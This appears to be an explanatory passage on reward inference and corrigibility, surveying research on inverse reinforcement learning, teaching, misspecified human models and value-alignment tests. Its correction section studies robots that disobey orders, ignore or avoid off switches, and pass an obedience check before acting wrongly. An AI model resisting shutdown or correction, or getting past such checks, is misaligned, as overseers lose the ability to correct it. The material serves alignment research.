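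Evidence from a different scene can help where more evidence from the same scene may not. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that a single policy does not determine the reward function, because for any assignment of long-term values to situations, some reward function explains the policy. In one class of problems, the policies of two agents who share a reward function determine it up to a constant, but only if the agents differ in the right way. Otherwise, either no reward function fits both policies or infinitely many do.

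People's inconsistency also helps. Someone with balanced priorities chooses the wide route less reliably than someone who puts clearance first, so the robot can tell them apart by asking repeatedly. But it has to know how inconsistent people are.

### What more evidence guarantees

If an agent gives the true reward function some probability at the start and has the right model of the person, its belief will concentrate on the true reward function and any others that fit the evidence equally well. If the model is wrong, the agent usually becomes just as certain, but its belief concentrates on the reward function whose predictions come closest to what the person does.

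Suppose the person's true weighting is clearance-first, but they answer carelessly, with a β of 1, and so choose the wide route about 63% of the time. The robot assumes a β of 5, and under that assumption a person with balanced weights would choose it 62% of the time. If the person picks the wide route in 13 of 20 answers, the robot becomes 99.9% certain of the balanced weighting. Asking about the scene with the chair does not correct this. The person takes the wide route there 61% of the time, while the robot's model predicts 44% for balanced weights and 91% for clearance-first, so balanced still fits better. The robot could notice that neither prediction fits well, but only if it compares them with the person's actual answers.

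This robot goes wrong partly because the weights in each of its three candidates add up to 1. If it could shrink both weights, answers about the two scenes would lead it to 0.16 for clearance and 0.04 for speed. Those weights have the right ratio and, with a β of 5, predict the careless answers exactly. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this. A robot that picks the weights that make the evidence most probable, with no limit on their size, takes the same actions whatever value of β it assumes. A robot that averages over its belief does not have this protection, because its starting probabilities favour weights of a certain size.

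### Errors in the model of the person

A wrong β is a mild error compared with ignoring that real people also misjudge consequences and neglect the future. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a nearly correct model of the person leads to a nearly correct reward.

In the worst case, a nearly correct model of a person can still produce a badly wrong estimate of their reward. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, Hong and colleagues construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation. The demonstrations are this person's most likely actions, yet the squared error in the learned reward is more than half the largest possible. The constructed person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. In the paper's example, someone picks a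 number between 0 and 1 and, if their reward parameter is below 0.001, is extremely strongly drawn to a tiny interval around the number the learner observes. The learner's model leaves out this attraction, so the learner infers the wrong parameter. Real people are unlikely to have quirks that match the data so precisely.

The second result is more encouraging:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average mismatch between the model and the person

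The mismatch is the KL divergence between the actions the model predicts and those the person takes, averaged over the situations the person visits. Halving the mismatch halves the bound. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. It roughly requires that once raising the clearance weight has made the short route less likely, raising it further does not make the short route more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption, but they expect many natural biases to satisfy it.

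The researchers tested the relationship with simulated people who underestimated randomness, cared too much about immediate reward or were still learning the task. They also recorded 10 people playing a version of Lunar Lander in which the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. Players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then gave the learner models of human play that combined this policy with near-perfect play. The learner inferred the position more accurately when its model more closely resembled the players.

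This test is favourable because the better models contained the correct answer and the learner had to infer only one number. The theory also assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, so it doesn't cover the ambiguity described above. It limits the error in the weights but not the regret, and Hong and colleagues point out that in some environments a small difference between reward functions leads to a large loss, as in the chair example.

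*Human irrationality* (2021) shows why the type of model matters. In its simulations, a learner inferred rewards far less accurately when it assumed that everyone was noisily rational than when it correctly modelled their irrationality. One simulated person could look only a few steps ahead, so they walked to a poor reward nearby without seeing a better one further away. A learner that assumed the person could see both concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good.

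### How many demonstrations good teaching needs

Even with a correct model, the estimate can take a long time to settle if the evidence is uninformative. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) measured how much time a good teacher saves. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the demonstration that rules out the most possible weights. They sketch a proof that, for teachers who always act the same way in the same situation, this rules out at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best possible set of demonstrations would. They tested the algorithm on two tasks about crossing terrain and two about choosing between treasures. With random starting points, the learner needed 16 times as many demonstrations to reach similar performance in the terrain tasks and 8 times as many in the treasure tasks.

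Eighty people then taught the same tasks, 10 in each group. Participants chose only where a demonstration started, and the software filled in the best path. Half were also advised to show all types of terrain and to start where the alternatives were nearly as good. The table gives the share of possible weights that the demonstrations did not rule out.

| Task | Optimal teachers without advice | Optimal teachers with advice | Left open without advice | Left open with advice | Left open by the algorithm |
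|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Dark terrain costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| Two equal treasures | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| One treasure worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

Only 5 of the 40 people without advice taught optimally, compared with 17 of the 40 with it. The reduction in uncertainty was statistically significant only for the second task. People commonly made the mistake of assuming that the longest path would be the most informative.

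A teacher can do better still by adapting to the learner. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze et al., 2019) proves that a teacher who knows the learner's current weights and update rule can bring the learner's expected reward within ε of the teacher's, using a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε). For example, if each demonstration halved the error in the weights, 7 demonstrations would reduce it to under 1% of its starting value and 14 to under 0.01%. The proof requires that the teacher always has a demonstration that moves the weights in nearly the right direction, and that the learner's features can express the reward.

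Real teachers can't read a learner's weights, so Kamalaruban and colleagues also tried a teacher who tests the learner every five rounds. This teacher shows whichever demonstration differs most in reward from what the learner would do. In a driving simulation, the learner improved nearly as fast as with the all-knowing teacher, though there is no proof that it always will. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) found that teaching could still work in a simulated driving task when the teacher saw only one of the learner's attempts per round, but also leaves the proof to future work.

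The method can fail badly if the learner cannot represent the objective. In one test, the teacher's objective favored driving in a lane reserved for shared cars, except when police were present. The learner could only add up separate scores for the lane and the police, so it could not learn the exception. The adaptive teacher kept demonstrating this lane because the learner did worst on it, but the demonstrations did not help, and the learner ended up worse overall than with random demonstrations. A person who repeats the same correction to a robot that lacks the relevant feature wastes effort in the same way.

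Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much a missing feature could matter. Their *teaching risk*, ρ, is the largest change in true reward that a feature change of size 1 could cause without the learner noticing. If the learner simply lacks some features, ρ is the length of the part of the true weight vector that covers those features. Suppose a person's weights are 0.8 for distance from the laptop, 0.36 for speed and 0.48 for distance from the phone, which form a vector of length 1. A robot missing only the phone feature has a teaching risk of 0.48, and one missing only the laptop feature has a risk of 0.8.

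Haug and colleagues prove that

difference in true reward < ε/σ + ρ × D

ε is how closely the learner matches the teacher on the features it can observe, and D is the largest possible distance between the feature totals of two policies. σ depends on how much the learner's view shrinks differences between the features. Practice can reduce ε, but not ρ. Even a robot that copies every demonstration perfectly, as far as it can tell, can lose up to 0.48 × D because of the phone.

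Perfect demonstrations can be a bad choice for such a learner. In the paper's example, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. An expert would go to the right-hand end and move between the best two cells. The learner could go to the left-hand end, where the rewards are worst, and what it observes would still match the demonstration. If the teacher instead gives up some reward and moves between the middle cell and the one to its right, the worst the learner can do is move between the middle cell and the one to its left.

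Haug and colleagues suggest adding features before giving more demonstrations. Their algorithm adds the feature that lowers the teaching risk most, lets the learner practise, and repeats. In simulated grids with 70 features to choose from, it clearly outperformed adding random features and did almost as well as simulating the learner's performance with every possible feature, which took far longer. The teacher must know the true weights and which features the learner lacks, so a person would need the robot to show its list of features.

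The learner can also improve faster by considering why the teacher chose an example instead of taking it at face value. Yuan and colleagues prove this in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, which introduced the scouts' second update. Their teacher sees a random batch of examples and picks the one that should bring the learner closest to the right weights. The teacher does not need to see those weights or use the same features as the learner, as long as the learner reports the score it gives each example. The proof assumes a teacher who chooses helpfully and a convex loss, meaning that the error has no misleading low points where learning could get stuck.

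### When a settled agent resists correction

An agent that has settled on the wrong objective treats later corrections as probable mistakes. Suppose the careless person notices that the coffee robot is 99.9% certain of the balanced weighting and starts answering perfectly. They would have to choose the wide route 17 times in a row, or 10 with the chair in the way, before the robot considered clearance-first more likely. If the robot had started with a probability of zero for clearance-first, no number of answers could raise it.

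Milli and colleagues study this in a setting where a person gives orders and the robot decides whether to follow them. If the person makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model can get better results on average by acting on its estimate of what they want than by always obeying. As the estimate improves, the robot follows fewer orders, until it follows only those that are best for the person. An outside observer would see the same decline in obedience if the estimate were wrong.

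In simulations with 10 possible actions and 10 features, robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed more than they should have, and could earn less than a robot that followed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but eventually learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. This conflicts with the advice to remove irrelevant features so that a robot learns faster. The safer choice depends on how much harm the robot would do by disobeying wrongly.

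They also propose a way to check whether the robot is missing a feature. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and works out what it would have done if each order had been its first. A robot that uses the weights that best fit the evidence should nearly always agree with a first order, because some set of weights usually makes that order optimal. If it often disagrees, it is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulation, this check improved the results of robots with missing features without harming the others.

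Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such protections depend on the rest of the robot working properly. In Carey's main example, a robot can take a careful action worth 1 or a bold action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which value is correct. One robot in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into +54, and this robot always chooses the bold action, whatever the person orders. The −50 outcome therefore occurs in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average reward by 2.5. No action can gain more than 2, so no strategy gives the person a positive expected reward.

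Adding an off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping, so it carries on. If the designers instead program the robot to always stop when told, the person can order the careful action and switch off any robot that ignores the order. This approach has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the problem returns if the robot can avoid situations where the switch works. Carey considers rewarding the robot for stopping, but a large reward makes even a working robot switch itself off. A reward equal to what the robot expects from continuing leaves it willing to avoid the switch for any tiny benefit.

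Carey also describes a robot that would pass the check proposed by Milli and colleagues. It mistakes a good action and a bad one for the same action, and always performs the bad one. During the trial period, the person repeatedly orders the good action, and the robot predicts every order correctly. Then it starts acting on its own and does the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would ignore that order forever.

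*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) accepts Carey's point that an agent can resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward function has the wrong form. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the concern to agents that modify themselves. Such an agent might discard concepts that don't help it earn reward, and corrections involving those concepts would then look like noise to it. The developers of this theoretical argument have not tested it on deployed systems.

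A correct model does not remove the problem entirely. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the inference ceiling in their block-building game, a limit on how sure a literal robot can become, arises whenever every good action for the true goal is also good for another goal. If the true goal has k equally good actions, the other goal has m, and the true goal starts with probability b, one perfectly chosen action can raise that probability only to mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). Further actions can raise it higher if the person gets the chance to take them.

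Carey does not dispute the theorems about agents with correct models, and Milli and colleagues agree that robots should err towards obedience for now. They differ on where the protection should come from. Carey wants a small, separately verified module that can stop the agent even if its beliefs, reward function and list of actions are all wrong, and thinks this is feasible within an assistance game. An agent that displays its objective could apply the same idea to edits. It might normally treat an edited weight as evidence, as Jeon and colleagues propose, but the person should also be able to overrule its belief outright.

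### A short test of alignment

A person who relies on noticing mistakes may not find a wrong estimate until it has done harm. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) instead design a short set of questions, like a driving test, that an agent passes only if its objective is good enough. They call an agent ε-value aligned if, from every starting situation, its behaviour earns a reward within ε of the best possible by the person's standard, and exactly aligned if ε is 0.

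The test is easier than learning the agent's whole reward function, because it only has to establish that the agent's weights lead to the right behaviour. Suppose the person puts clearance first. The table shows what their choices in four scenes require of the coffee robot's clearance weight, c, and speed weight, s.

| Scene | Route the person wants | What the robot's weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
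| No laptop on the table | Short | s > 0 |
| Wide route faster than usual | Wide | 0.8c > 0.3s |
| Usual scene | Wide | 0.8c > 0.6s |
| Chair in the way | Wide | 0.8c > 0.9s |

If the first and last conditions hold, so do the other two. The person therefore only needs to ask which route the robot prefers with no laptop and which it prefers with the chair in the way. They can ask both questions without waiting for someone to move a chair. A robot with balanced weights fails the second question, because 0.40 is less than 0.45. The robot that had learned weights of 0.63 and 0.37 passes both.

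Brown and colleagues' general method derives such conditions from the person's best actions and deletes the redundant ones, much as the set-cover method does for demonstrations. For a test, the conditions must be strict, because if they allowed ties, a robot with weights of zero would pass despite having no reason to choose one action over another.

The test can provably guarantee exact alignment if the robot acts optimally by its own reward function and that function is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. If the robot can report its weights, the tester needs only one question. If it can only report the reward of individual situations, the tester needs at most one question per feature. The tester can also ask which of two behaviours the robot prefers. Two such comparisons were enough in a small grid where a robot had to reach a goal without entering water.

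This guarantee doesn't hold for a robot that only shows its actions and might follow any policy. A robot that picked between two routes at random would pass a ten-question test about once in a thousand attempts, and no finite number of questions reduces this to zero. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing situations for testing such robots. The most accurate used situations from the demonstrations that the set-cover method would use for teaching. Another used only the situations behind the non-redundant conditions, and it needed fewer questions but made more errors.

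Most people can't state their own weights, so the researchers also built tests from people's preferences. An algorithm asks the person to compare pairs of behaviours, then discards redundant comparisons. It can also drop comparisons where the options differ by less than a threshold ε, so that a robot does not fail over trivial disagreements. In simulated driving with a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and accuracy hardly improved after 50 comparisons. One perfect test used only 6 of the 100 comparisons collected. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the resulting test was 72% accurate. The pilot was too preliminary to show how much of the drop came from human error and how much from features the person and the robot did not share.

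A test for one environment may also miss problems in another. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially built environments can be enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same situations and the same reward function, even if the available actions and their effects differ. The number of environments needed to learn the reward function to a similar precision grows with the number of situations and the precision required. But the two-environment test requires a tester who can build any environment and read the robot's complete policy in it, including what the robot would do in situations it never reaches.

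All the tests that use stated weights or preferences assume that the agent's answers come from the same objective as its behaviour. This is not always true of language models, so a tester would also have to check their answers against their behaviour.
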